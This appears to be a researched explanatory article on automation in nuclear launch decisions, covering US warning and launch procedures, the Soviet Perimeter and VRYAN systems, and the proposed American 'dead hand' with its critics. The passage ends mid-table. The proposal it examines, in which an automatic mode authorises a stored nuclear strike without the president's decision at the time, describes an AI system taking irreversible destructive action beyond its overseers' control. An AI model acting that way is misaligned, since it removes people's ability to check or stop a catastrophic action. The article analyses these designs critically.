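# AI in nuclear launch decisions: proposals for decision support and automatic retaliation

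## How is a nuclear attack detected and a launch ordered today?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its forces. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s, and some strategists now want to give them a larger role. Depending on the proposal, a machine would help judge whether an attack is real, advise leaders on how to respond, or retaliate if the leaders are dead or out of contact. Supporters mostly argue that people deliberate slowly compared with how fast missiles fly, while opponents mostly worry about errors, because a ballistic missile can't be recalled after launch.

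The effect of any of these proposals depends on how attacks are detected and launches ordered now, and the American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems within it. Much of the detail is classified, so public accounts rely on released documents and interviews with retired officials.

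According to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, crews must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. These two demands shape the whole chain, and they conflict. A lock or an extra check protects against an unauthorised launch, but it can also jam or cause a delay when the order is genuine.

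### From launch to warning

If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, American satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of its exhaust, almost at once according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, and within minutes of lift-off according to Cortino and Murphy. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. So far the sensors have measured heat and movement, which do not show whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional.

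A 2011 STRATCOM instruction describes in unusual detail what the warning crews do next. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained it under freedom-of-information law, and Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since, but Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. The instruction divides warning into three jobs. Detection means spotting a launch among aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from the event's direction and location whether it threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means telling the command centres who, what, when and where.

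Each job involves a trade-off between catching real events and avoiding false reports. STRATCOM can adjust the balance but can never eliminate false reports, according to the instruction. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders have chosen speed and accept more false reports. For an attack on North America, the priorities are reversed, and the instruction repeatedly calls for "unambiguous" information. Hayes finds that word close to delusional, given how degraded real information tends to be. The same satellites and main ground station serve both missions. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift at the Colorado base that runs the satellites, and hundreds in a day during recent wars.

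The next warning comes from radar at five large sites, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, each with a range of about 3,000 miles. Knight-Boyle estimates that these radars could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched. They use the missile's track to calculate where it came from and where it will land, but the predicted landing point is much less reliable for a glide vehicle that manoeuvres after leaving its rocket.

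Adding radar to infrared satisfies a rule called dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service describes as drawing on two independent sources that work on different physical principles. This helps prevent false alarms. Sunlight on high cloud may look like a rocket to an infrared sensor, but it will not return a radar echo, and whatever confuses a radar is unlikely to give off heat like a rocket's at the same moment.

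The rule has limits that matter for any plan to automate it. It sets a standard for confidence in the warning but does not bind the president, who could order a launch on the satellite report alone, before radar can confirm or contradict it. The rule also depends on sensor coverage. The former Pentagon adviser Peter Hays (a different person from Hayes) points out in *On the Precipice* (2026) that the United States has shut its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to an attack from the south. Having two kinds of sensor also helps less when the fault lies in the computers that process their data, as in 1979, when a training tape produced a false attack warning at NORAD.

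### Conferences, president, crews

Attack assessment means judging what has been launched, by whom, how much of it and at what targets. NORAD's commander does this for North America, and STRATCOM takes over if the responsible command cannot do it. The assessment moves up through a series of telephone conferences. The conferences have different names in different accounts, but in each account duty officers confer first, more senior people join as confidence grows, and the president joins last. Robert Kehler, a retired STRATCOM commander, described this to Knight-Boyle as a graduated, bottom-up process. In a massive surprise attack, the officers on duty would probably bring in the president immediately.

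The president would then be in an emergency conference, hearing the sensor data and his advisers' assessment of it, quite possibly while aides rush him to a bunker or an aircraft. Once he wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon command centre opens a formal decision conference. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. STRATCOM can also draw up a new plan on the spot, which it calls adaptive planning. This works for a handful of weapons, but planning a new strike with hundreds would take longer than the crisis allows, partly because lawyers review even hurried plans.

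The president alone decides whether to launch. No law requires him to consult anyone, and he may give the order even if every adviser objects. According to a separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the brief says doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, than to a refusal. Consultation takes time, and officers have less time to question an order when the military has woken the president because missiles are in the air than when he calls unexpectedly to ask for a strike.

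To order a launch, the president proves his identity by reading a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon centre then broadcasts an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that the crews need. Command aircraft take over if the fixed centres are destroyed. Cortino and Murphy write that one of the four E-4B command aircraft is always in the air, whereas Knight-Boyle writes that one is always ready to take off within minutes, which would give less protection against a surprise attack.

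Five crews of two officers each look after a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe, enter the plan number, and turn their keys together at the set time. Each crew's turn counts as a vote, and two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if three crews refused. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain.

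### How many minutes

| Stage | Usual figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile from Russia | About 30 minutes | Approximate; varies with the route (Congressional Research Service) |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine near the US coast | About half that | Approximate (Congressional Research Service) |
| Radar detection of an intercontinental missile | About 10 minutes after launch | Estimate (Knight-Boyle) |
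| President's time to take in the report and decide | Under 10 minutes | Estimate by outside analysts (Congressional Research Service) |
| Sending the order | About 1 minute | Outside account (Knight-Boyle) |
| Land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after the order | Outside account (Knight-Boyle) |
| Submarine missiles ready to fire | About 15 minutes after the order | Outside account (Knight-Boyle) |

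The most quoted estimate of the time left to decide is under ten minutes, and rough arithmetic makes it plausible. If a missile's flight takes 30 minutes, radar confirmation uses ten and sending the order and firing uses three, which leaves 17. The conferences, the briefing, the move to a safe place and the identity check must all fit within those 17 minutes. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast would arrive in about 15 minutes, and although radar would detect it sooner, little time would remain. Ronald Reagan, in a memoir that Knight-Boyle quotes, remembered having six minutes to decide.

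The deadline applies only to what the attack would destroy. This includes land-based missiles, whose silo positions Russia knows, and the command system's fixed centres. The Congressional Research Service treats the loss of command and control as more important than the loss of the missiles. Submarines at sea do not face this deadline. Their missiles take about a quarter of an hour to launch, but they can still fire the next day if someone is alive to give the order and there is a working communications link to carry it.

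### Launching on warning or riding it out

A president who hears of an incoming attack can therefore launch on warning or ride out the attack. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Ride-out means absorbing the attack and then deciding. Writers use a third term, "launch under attack", in different ways. In the Congressional Research Service brief, it means a prompt launch, before most of the warheads explode. Hays uses it only for a launch that waits for the first nuclear explosions on American or allied soil, which are much safer evidence of an attack. The United States plans for all of these and deliberately does not say which it would choose.

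Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wanted to eliminate launch on warning from the president's options. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) argues that launch on warning makes the nuclear posture unstable, and that deterrence should rest on retaliation after an attack, backed by a command system robust enough to survive one. Opponents of launch on warning usually cite past false warnings as evidence. If a president had launched within the half-hour in response to one of them, it would have started a nuclear war when there had been no attack.

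Defenders of the prompt option reply that a president can always choose to wait. They argue that no sensible adviser would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack, and that an enemy is easier to deter when it must plan for both a fast and a slow response. NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risk, reports that STRATCOM also objects to the phrase "hair trigger" because it ignores the safeguards and deliberate actions required before any launch.

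Most of those safeguards protect against a launch that the president did not order. They do little to stop one that he orders in good faith on a mistaken warning. Ride-out removes that danger, but retaliation then depends on leaders and communication links surviving the first strike. The two kinds of machine proposals address these different risks. Decision support is meant to prevent a hasty decision on bad information by improving warning and advice. Fear of decapitation, an attack that kills or isolates the leaders who can order retaliation, leads people to consider a system that could respond without them.

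Russia, like the United States, runs a large Cold War system under a single decision-maker. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after a strike that destroys its leadership. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes China's network as simpler, with less old hardware to work around. India and Pakistan give the decision to collective bodies led by their prime ministers and keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which raises worries about single points of failure. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with home. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

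### What the machines do now, and where they could do more

"AI" covers at least three sorts of program in this debate, and they go wrong in different ways.

A fixed-rule program follows rules that a programmer wrote. For example, it flags a heat source that is brighter than a set level and moves like a rocket. The same input gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. The program can fail in situations that nobody thought to write a rule for.

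Engineers don't write a trained classifier's rule themselves, but give it many labelled examples, such as rocket plumes, fires and reflections, and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The classifier then gives each new event a score, and people must choose the score at which an alarm sounds. It can detect patterns too subtle to write down, but it can also give a confident score to an event unlike any of its examples, and the reason may be hard to determine.

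A language model learns to continue a passage by training on a very large body of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. It could summarise intelligence reports, draft response options or argue for one of them. Its output is open-ended prose that may differ from one run to the next and may be false even when it reads fluently.

From the start, the warning system has included computers that follow fixed rules. Hays traces them from SAGE, the 1950s air-defence network that processed radar data on large computers, through the early missile-warning radars, whose processors filtered cluttered echoes, to the satellites of the 1970s, which automatically separated missile plumes from the background. The 2011 instruction describes computers between the sensors and the officers that received sensor reports, removed duplicates that had arrived by a second route and passed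 the results to other computers. In the launch centres, the crew enters a plan number and the machine sets the targets. People still make the assessment, run the conferences, choose the response, check the codes and turn the keys.

An automatic process has a human in the loop if it cannot continue until a person acts. Missile crews are in the loop, for example, because no missile launches until they turn their keys. A process has a human on the loop if it runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. A single setting can make the difference. Under the 2011 instruction, operators handling warnings of regional missile attacks had to take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, and a site commander could reduce that to one in a crisis. If the commander could have reduced it to zero, the operators would have been on the loop.

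In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers much of the process that leads up to a decision, possibly including the software that selects which signals an officer sees. But "in the loop" doesn't specify how much the human must understand, so it also describes an officer who approves a machine's assessment in five seconds without checking it.

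A machine, or a more capable machine than the present one, could enter the American chain at six places:

1. **Detection.** Picking a launch out of the background. This is largely automatic now.
2. **Assessment.** Judging what was launched, by whom, how much and at what. Software correlates the data and commanders give the verdict.
3. **Options.** Preparing responses or adapting them to the attack. STRATCOM's planners do this, with legal review.
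4. **Recommendation.** Advising the president which option to take, or whether to wait. This is the work of the people in the conference.
5. **Transmission.** Turning the decision into an authenticated order and getting it through damaged links.
6. **Launch.** Checking the order and firing. Crews do this with codes and keys.

The president's decision falls between recommendation and transmission. Software at the first four places is decision support as long as a person really decides. A dead hand, a system to ensure retaliation when leaders are dead, cut off or too slow, has to replace the president's decision at the time with an order given in advance, a transfer of authority to someone else, or the machine's assessment.

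Advocates use the word "backstop" for two different kinds of system. A retaliation backstop ensures a response after the ordinary chain has failed, as Britain's letters of last resort are meant to do. It serves the demand that weapons always work when ordered, and its worst failure is to fire when there was no attack. A warning backstop catches a false alarm that the ordinary chain has let through. It serves the demand that weapons never fire without good cause, and it does most harm by dismissing a real attack.

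## What did the Soviet Union automate?

The Soviet Union used machines in nuclear decisions in two ways. Perimeter, which some Soviet officers nicknamed the Dead Hand, automated parts of retaliation. VRYAN, a computer model that the KGB ran in the 1980s, scored the balance of power to warn of an American first strike. Supporters of an American dead hand cite Perimeter as a precedent, but the people who built it contradict one another about how much it could do by itself.

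Perimeter grew out of a fear of decapitation. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear took hold in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a missile adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

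### From the war room to the missiles

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. A later book chapter, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, covers much of the same ground but leans heavily on Blair's work, so it is only partly a separate witness. With Hoffman's account, they give this sequence:

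1. The leaders switch the system on. In a crisis, the General Staff, the top military command, sends what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station. It contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the station can then act without Moscow. The supreme commander must have authorised this kind of retaliation in advance.
2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Different accounts list light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure.
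3. Equipment checks the link to the leadership. If the link works, the leaders can still decide for themselves. A dead link could just be a broken cable, so it counts as a sign that the leaders are gone only if the sensors have also registered explosions.
4. Duty officers, in a bunker that Hoffman describes as a concrete globe, go through a checklist of three conditions: authorisation, explosions and loss of contact. If all three hold, they launch the command rockets.
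5. The command rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and unlock codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then fire without any action by their crews. Relay stations could probably pass the order to submarines and bombers.

The Soviet military rehearsed the last part on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, a radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it from space to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and took them for an ordinary test. The exercise showed that a rocket could carry an order past the local crews, but not who or what would give the order in a war. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to an article in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel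 assigned to perfect it.

### How automatic was it?

Much of the best testimony comes from interviews that John Hines, who worked for a Pentagon contractor, conducted with Soviet officers and engineers around the end of the Cold War. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile engineer Viktor Surikov says that he and his staff designed a fully automatic trigger. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Surikov's director and the party secretary in charge of military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said in September 1993 that the trigger "was never realized".

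Nine months earlier, Korobushin himself had told Hines the opposite. In the notes of that conversation, also from the National Security Archive, he describes a system already in place that would fire every remaining missile, without anyone pushing a button, after its sensors detected a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure. Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, and Korobushin replied that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis. That answer is reassuring about peacetime, but it doesn't explain what the system would do if something went wrong during a crisis.

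Kataev supported Korobushin's account. In OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, a Pentagon collection of the same interviews, he says the centre could order the command rockets to launch directly, or a decision maker there could release a block and leave the launch to sensors near each rocket. However, Kataev had taken part in Korobushin's interview, so they are hardly independent witnesses. Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff strategist, sided with Surikov. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes him as saying that the military had explored such systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them.

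Hoffman also says that the Soviets planned full automation and dropped it as too risky. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a more specific reason against a design that used a timer. A leader could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would then launch unless a stop order arrived within a set period. The leader could cancel after a false alarm, and retaliation would still follow if he died. But the stop order could fail to get through or fail to work, and the system would then start a war over a false alarm. The chapter concludes that, by all indications, the Soviets never deployed this version.

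The version most familiar from the American debate resembles that rejected design. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) says that Perimeter, once active, stays in constant contact with the leadership. In this account, the system treats a loss of contact as a sign that an American strike has killed the leaders, and launches the command rockets. The article mentions neither explosion sensors nor duty officers. Without the sensors, a communications failure in a crisis would be enough to start a nuclear war. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), in the same magazine, instead says that the system hands launch authority to a lower-level official. It also describes the system as rules-based, with no machine learning.

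Blair's account falls between these. He mentions a small team at the radio station that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else is automatic. The team may be Hoffman's duty officers, in which case the disagreement is about whether they could refuse.

Surikov's testimony deserves the most weight on the automatic trigger because he had designed it and had little reason to invent its rejection. The evidence therefore suggests that the Soviet Union automated the sensing and the relay of orders but left the launch of the command rockets to people. It isn't conclusive, because the records of these interviews are based on notes, and Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems.

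It is unclear how much of a check the officers would have been. They would have been underground, with no contact with their superiors and evidence of nuclear explosions above them. Thompson (2009) spoke with Yarynich at length for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article in *Wired*, and asked him what he would do there alone. "I cannot say if I would push the button," he answered. Thompson points out that soldiers train to follow checklists. An officer who followed his checklist would add little judgement of his own, although he could notice something the designers hadn't thought of.

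### A reason to wait

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Russian sources, say the system's builders wanted to restrain their own side. A guarantee of retaliation would "cool down all these hotheads" who might otherwise launch too early in a crisis. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces the passage.

The Soviet military expected to have little left to launch after riding out an attack. A.S. Kalashnikov, who had tested missiles for the armed forces, calculated that only 2 per cent of the missiles could still be launched after an all-out strike, mainly because the command links would fail. In interviews collected by OSD Net Assessment, he says two research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent. By any of these estimates, a leader who waited for proof of an attack would probably lose the ability to respond. Korobushin said the control system was therefore built for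 speed. Satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, radar would confirm it with about 14 minutes left, and an order from Moscow would reach every launch site in 13 seconds.

With Perimeter, the leader no longer had to decide in those 14 minutes on the strength of the warning alone. He could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, no warheads would land, the sensors would register nothing, and the duty officers would have no reason to act. If it was true, retaliation would follow even if he was dead.

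This only works if the leader trusts the system to survive and function, and there is reason to doubt that Soviet leaders did. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet position was to strike first if war looked certain, because the people who knew the forces best didn't believe they could survive an attack and respond effectively. Switching Perimeter on would also have replaced one risk with another, that of an accidental launch. Blair thought that danger impossible to calculate but clearly greater in a crisis, which is when leaders would activate the system.

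Secrecy didn't affect this restraint, because the Soviet leaders knew about Perimeter. But it weakened the system as a deterrent against the United States, because American planners who hadn't heard of it would have found an attack on the Soviet leadership as promising as before. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." According to Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the Soviets kept Perimeter secret because they were secretive by habit, worried that the Americans would find a way to disable it, and had built it partly to deter themselves.

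Perimeter survived the Soviet Union, according to later statements, but they contain little about how it works now. In December 1992 Korobushin spoke of it as in place, and in October 1993 Blair wrote that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes it as later serving as a reserve communications channel, with command rockets that a person had to launch. Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that upgrades were continuing, though Thompson thought the system was on a lower level of alert. In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the system existed and was on combat duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, invoked the "Dead Hand" as a threat during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, but he did not reveal whether officers still make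 the final decision.

### VRYAN and the search for signs of war

Perimeter would have responded to nuclear explosions, while VRYAN dealt with strategic warning, the much vaguer task of judging whether an enemy is preparing to attack. VRYAN's name comes from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB's related effort to collect evidence abroad was called Operation RYAN, a name that omits the word for "surprise".

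The model dated from 1979 and drew on military, political and economic indicators, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Its database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to a once-secret American review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. A weight is a number that people choose to represent how much an element matters. The program could add up the elements consistently, but the result still depended on people's judgement about which elements to include and how to weight them.

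*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, says a special KGB unit ran the program to score the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The program was meant to warn when Soviet relative strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. But a country can fall behind because its economy is stagnating, even when its rival is not preparing an attack. A model that treats weakness as a sign of danger will show growing danger whether or not the rival is preparing to attack.

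In early 1981 the KGB used a computer program, apparently this one, to assess world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, compares this estimate to a long-range weather forecast and the Politburo's response to a full-scale hurricane alert. That May, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In November, KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some other countries received their first lists of things to look for. In January 1982 Moscow told the stations on alert to make this work a high priority. Fischer can't establish exactly what triggered the alert and suggests that American psychological warfare operations near Soviet borders may have contributed, so the computer estimate was at most one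 cause.

These orders told officers that an attack was being prepared and required them to report signs of it, which could lead them to report ambiguous events they would once have ignored. Headquarters would then receive more warning signs, even though the only change might be that its officers were looking harder. According to Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer whom Fischer cites, information from the programme went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Fischer also found that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting it. Kataev remembered a similar bias throughout the system, with assessments of the enemy reaching the leadership skewed towards the greatest possible threat because overestimating was considered safer. Combining thousands of reports doesn't correct such a bias, because it cancels out only random errors.

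Some of the signs were real events with innocent explanations. In autumn 1983 NATO held a large series of exercises that ended with Able Archer, a rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive lists features that resembled preparations for war. Aircraft flew 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence, commands moved to their alternate war headquarters, and participants sometimes called bomber sorties nuclear "strikes". An observer with a checklist of war preparations would have recorded all of these. The Soviets put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge did not respond in kind. They acted on instinct and without guidance, but the advisory board thought their decision had reduced the danger.

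How close this came to war is still disputed. American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed Soviet alarm as mostly propaganda, but the advisory board later judged it genuine. Soviet officers disagreed too. Akhromeyev told Hines in 1991 that war had not seemed imminent, and that Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB defector who revealed much about RYAN, had made up his account to improve his standing in the West. Akhromeyev argued mainly that the General Staff would not have shared its secrets with a KGB officer. That casts doubt on what Gordievsky knew about military plans, but not on what he knew about the KGB's orders to its stations. But Gelii Batenin, a general who had worked for Akhromeyev, knew RYAN well and could remember no tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis, according to Hines and colleagues.

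## What would an American dead hand do?

The United States has no counterpart to Perimeter, and the best-known plan for one comes from outside analysts, not the government. Adam Lowther, who had held federal nuclear policy posts, and Curtis McGiffin, who is a retired Air Force colonel, published the idea in 2019 and expanded it in 2024. The 2019 version noted that the views were theirs and not the Pentagon's. In 2020, The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* reported no sign that the American military had such a system or was seeking one.

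Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons may leave a president six minutes at most to decide how to respond to an attack. They call this loss of time “attack-time compression.” At present the president decides after sensors have detected a possible attack. Under their plan, the president would approve responses to particular kinds of attack in advance. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fits it, and direct the forces to carry it out.

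They point out that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because "the system itself would determine the response" from its own assessment of the incoming weapons. Perimeter could only launch whatever was left, while the American system would select from several responses. Two weeks later, Field (2019) noted in *Strangelove redux* that it also would not have to wait for a nuclear explosion. The president would not have to be dead either, and the plan is in effect launch on warning with the president's decision made in advance.

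Lowther and McGiffin offered this as the last of four options. The United States could instead build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had as little time to react as the United States did and more reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all of these and wrote that the choice among them was not their main concern.

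They also conceded that the technology has limits. A program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way, so they thought a narrow system was more feasible than one that learns for itself. They called AI "no panacea". In their most cautious passage, AI only helps people detect an attack and find the planned option that best meets criteria "designed by programmers". They did not explain how those criteria would relate to the president's wishes.

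### The first objections

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data. He also doubted that the United States needed the system, because if the country's second-strike force can survive an attack, it can accept less warning time and retaliate later.

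O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, was more worried that information in a crisis would be false or incomplete. Every stone on a Go board is in plain view, but an enemy preparing for war has every reason to feed false data to American sensors, and once the fighting starts it may destroy the satellites and links that carry the real data. People would struggle with this too, but O'Brien saw no evidence that a computer would do better.

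O'Brien had no objection to automation in intelligence work. In 1962 the United States photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island without that knowledge. O'Brien argued that software that made the connection in time would have been very valuable, but that it should help people decide, not decide for them. To keep the president in command, he preferred cheaper measures, such as mobile command posts, letters of last resort for submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

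Lowther (2019) replied that October, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, that critics had turned the article into a straw man. He said that he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title to draw readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of their four options. But he did not withdraw the AI option. He wrote that detect-decide-direct might well become "decide-detect-direct", and that AI would then have a role. He also complained that sceptics expect perfection from a machine while accepting that people make mistakes under stress. He argued that the United States has avoided nuclear disasters through layers of checks, and that AI would need layers too. This reasonably answers anyone who demands a perfect machine, but Lowther did not describe the layers.

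Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, found the proposal too vague to evaluate. They asked which parts of the command system might use deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks. They identified 99 component systems from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged about 39 per cent to be plausible candidates. If the same share holds for the highest public estimate of 240 systems, there would be about 93 candidates. Many of the candidates handle signals and communications, far removed from any launch decision. But Reiner and Wehsener asked how errors would build up when dozens of fallible components pass information to one another, and whether two kinds of sensor would still give independent confirmation.

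### The 2024 design

Lowther and McGiffin's second article, published in War on the Rocks in 2024, is much more specific. The process starts with a meeting. After a president's election, in peacetime, advisers take him through a comprehensive set of scenarios for an enemy first strike, and he picks a response to each. The system stores his choices. It then runs in one of two modes:

- **Manual mode.** The system processes warning data faster than the present one does. Once the president is in a decision conference, it shows him the stored response that comes closest to fitting the attack.
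- **Automatic mode.** The system detects the attack, finds the closest stored response and authorises it.

In a crisis the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary that he had done so.

Lowther and McGiffin borrow the idea of planning the top-level decisions in advance from the Rational Behavior Model, a design for controlling robot vehicles. *The Rational Behavior Model* (1993), from the Naval Postgraduate School, divides the software into strategic, tactical and execution levels. In the nuclear version, people would settle the strategic level beforehand, and AI would only help to interpret sensor data. In later work on the model, *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues write limits into a vehicle's orders. These include "permission prerequisites", which are steps that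 the vehicle may not take until a person approves. Lowther and McGiffin mention no such approval before an automatic launch.

As their main safeguard, Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different design do each AI task, such as deciding whether a heat signature comes from an intercontinental missile. The result would move forward only if all the algorithms agreed; otherwise a person would have to step in. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. The value of the safeguard depends on how often different algorithms make the same mistake.

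The design answers some of the 2019 critics better than others. It gives Reiner and Wehsener the detail they asked for about AI's role, at least for the satellite data, and it keeps the rule of dual phenomenology. Lowther and McGiffin reply that the warning system already collects plenty of training data. This is convincing for missile plumes, because the satellites detect real launches all the time, but it does not address Horowitz's point about recognising a nuclear attack as a whole. The article does not directly answer O'Brien's worry about lost data, since it does not specify whether an algorithm that has lost its data feed counts as disagreeing.

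### One attack in both modes

Suppose a president decides in advance to answer a large Russian attack on American missile silos with a strike on Russian bases that avoids the big cities. Two years later, during a crisis, Russia launches 200 missiles from silos. The steps in this hypothetical example follow the 2024 design and current American procedure.

| Step | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
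| Detection | Algorithms examine the satellite data and agree that missiles are in flight | The same |
| Confirmation | Radar detects the missiles about ten minutes after launch, and the algorithms agree on their number and likely targets | The same |
| Matching | Software finds the stored scenario closest to the attack | The same |
| Decision | The president sees his earlier choice and can accept it, change it or wait | The system authorises the stored response |
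| Order | The president proves his identity and the Pentagon sends the codes | The design does not specify what supplies the codes |
| Launch | Crews check the codes and turn their keys | The design does not specify whether crews still do this |

Both modes save some processing time, but neither can make a radar detect a missile before it rises above the horizon. Automatic mode therefore saves time mainly by skipping the president's conference. The system could authorise the strike while the president is alive and on the telephone, listening to an officer who doubts the warning.

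The gaps in the last two rows matter because of equipment the United States already has. According to The War Zone, crews in the missile fields have to send a routine "stand-down" command every six hours. If they fail to respond within ten minutes, the missiles start checking for a launch order from a command aircraft. They still can't launch without a valid code from outside. Until the early 1990s, the United States also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order over the missile fields, much like Perimeter's. Reiner and Wehsener write that the United States never built them into a dead hand because it feared accidents.

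The equipment for launching missiles without their crews exists, but a person currently has to start the process. A system that could authorise a strike and produce valid codes would remove the need for that person. Even if the crews stayed in place, they would be a weak check, because they could use the codes to confirm that an order was authentic, but not to find out whether a president gave it that night or chose it from a list two years earlier.

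### An attack that nobody planned for

Suppose an unidentified submarine in the Pacific fires six missiles at the early-warning radar in Alaska and the satellite base in Colorado. No stored scenario looks like this. One covers a huge Russian attack that begins with the warning sites, and the president's response uses hundreds of warheads. Another covers a handful of North Korean missiles aimed at Hawaii, and his response is a small strike on North Korea. The system is supposed to find the closest match, but Lowther and McGiffin do not explain how it would measure closeness.

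A simple method would be to give each feature of the attack a mismatch score, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The program would multiply each score by a weight that reflects the feature's importance, then add up the results. These scores are made up for illustration:

| Feature | Mismatch with the large Russian attack | Mismatch with the small North Korean attack |
|---|---|---|
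| Number of missiles | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Targets | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attacker (unknown) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

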